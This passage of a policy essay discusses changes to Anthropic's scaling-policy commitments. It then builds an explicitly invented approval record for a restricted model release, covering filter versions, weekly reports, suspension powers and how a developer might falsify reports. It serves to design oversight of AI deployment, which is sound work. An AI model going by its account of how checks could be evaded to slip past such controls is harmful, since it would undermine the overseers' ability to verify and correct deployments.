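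Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, an extremely capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue convincingly that its catastrophic risks are contained, and Anthropic can't yet match them. If one strong competitor is careless, neither promise applies. In April the company clarified that it also remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it did in November. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required that pause or can stop the company from ending it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. The February rewrite moved Anthropic from something close to a requirement towards relying on its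 own willingness.

Later rewrites also gave outsiders more power. Since 29 April, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic also needs the trust to approve a Risk Report if the company's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous anyway. However, the board could remove these powers from the policy through the procedure it used in February.

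An outside approver can protect herself for the length of one approval by naming the edition of the policy that applies, so that a later edition doesn't change the terms, and by asking for notice before the developer amends it. She should not rely on the developer's regular reports to learn about changes. Under the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company can depart from the safeguards it has described if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, generally in its next Risk Report. These reports come out every three to six months and may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic relaxed a safeguard the day after one report's cut-off date, the change might not appear in a report for about seven months.

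### An approval record

A short written record can give the approver that information much sooner. In this invented example, an agency approves a restricted release of a model called Heron 4.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Heron 4, build 4.0.7, with the digital fingerprint of its weights in Annex A |
| Permitted users | The 40 companies in Annex B, to find and repair flaws in their own software |
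| Safeguards | Request filter, version 12; exploit-writing off; staff able to cut off an account within one hour |
| Dates | From 1 March 2027 to noon on 28 May 2027; silence does not extend the approval |
| Conditions | A report every Friday giving the build, filter version, number of users and any incidents; a repeat of the agency's tests by 31 March |
| New review | Further training; a filter that lets through more attacks of any kind than version 12; a new user or use; a failed test; a newly discovered way past the filter |
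| Suspension | The agency's director or the developer's head of safety, acting alone, by written notice with reasons; the developer cuts off access within four hours; the agency's director decides within seven days whether to restore it |
| Rule changes | The developer's safety policy of 1 February 2027 applies until expiry; 30 days' notice of any amendment |
| Signatures | For the developer, its chief executive and the chair of its board's safety committee; for the agency, its director and the export control official named in Annex C |

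The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the weights file. If anyone alters the file, the code changes, so the agency can check the model's identity without reading the weights. The filter needs its own version number because a developer can change the filter without changing the weights.

Each signatory also confirms in writing that she has authority to sign and knows of nobody else whose consent is needed. The agreement binds the office rather than the person who signs, so it also applies to a new director. It can't remove powers that a statute gives the agency, and it doesn't bind departments that haven't signed. AISI would have needed a signature from the White House, which might have refused to sign.

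Suppose that by 12 April customers are complaining that the filter blocks harmless requests. The developer has a less strict version 13 ready and tests it against the current version on the same requests.

| | Version 12 | Version 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks let through, of 2,000 | 40 | 80 |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 2,000 | 120 | 40 |

Version 13 lets through more attacks than version 12, so it needs a new review, and version 12 stays in use in the meantime. With a test set of only 100 attacks, version 12 would let through about two and version 13 about four, and the developer could plausibly attribute the difference to chance.

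The developer sends the agency both sets of results and the text of the 40 additional attacks. The agency's testers find that 31 of them are requests for help in locating flaws, which defenders also need, and nine are attempts to obtain working attack code. The agency refuses version 13 for all 40 companies but offers to allow it for 12 that have their own security teams, if the developer first blocks the nine. The developer does so in version 13.1, which lets through 71 attacks, and the testers confirm the result. All four signatories sign an amendment on 26 April that names the 12 companies and the new version. The approval still expires on 28 May.

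If the developer had switched on version 13 without asking, Friday's report would have shown the wrong filter number. The agency's director could then have suspended access without having to prove the change was dangerous. A dishonest developer could falsify the report, so the agency should also have its own account and occasionally send some of the test requests through it.

The agency should compare every new filter with version 12, not with the previous version. If each change could let through a fifth more attacks than the last version, four changes could raise the number of attacks that get through from 40 to about 83, even though no single change looked large. Changes that only tighten the filter should require notice within a day but not consent, because otherwise the developer would have to leave a known hole open while it waited for consent.

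If an approval has an expiry date, the agency could use the renewal to demand unrelated concessions from a developer whose customers now depend on the model. The record could limit this risk by allowing the agency to refuse renewal only because of a missed condition or new evidence about the model. The developer of Heron 4 should apply for renewal by 28 April, in case the agency needs 30 days, and warn the 40 companies that they may lose access at noon on 28 May.
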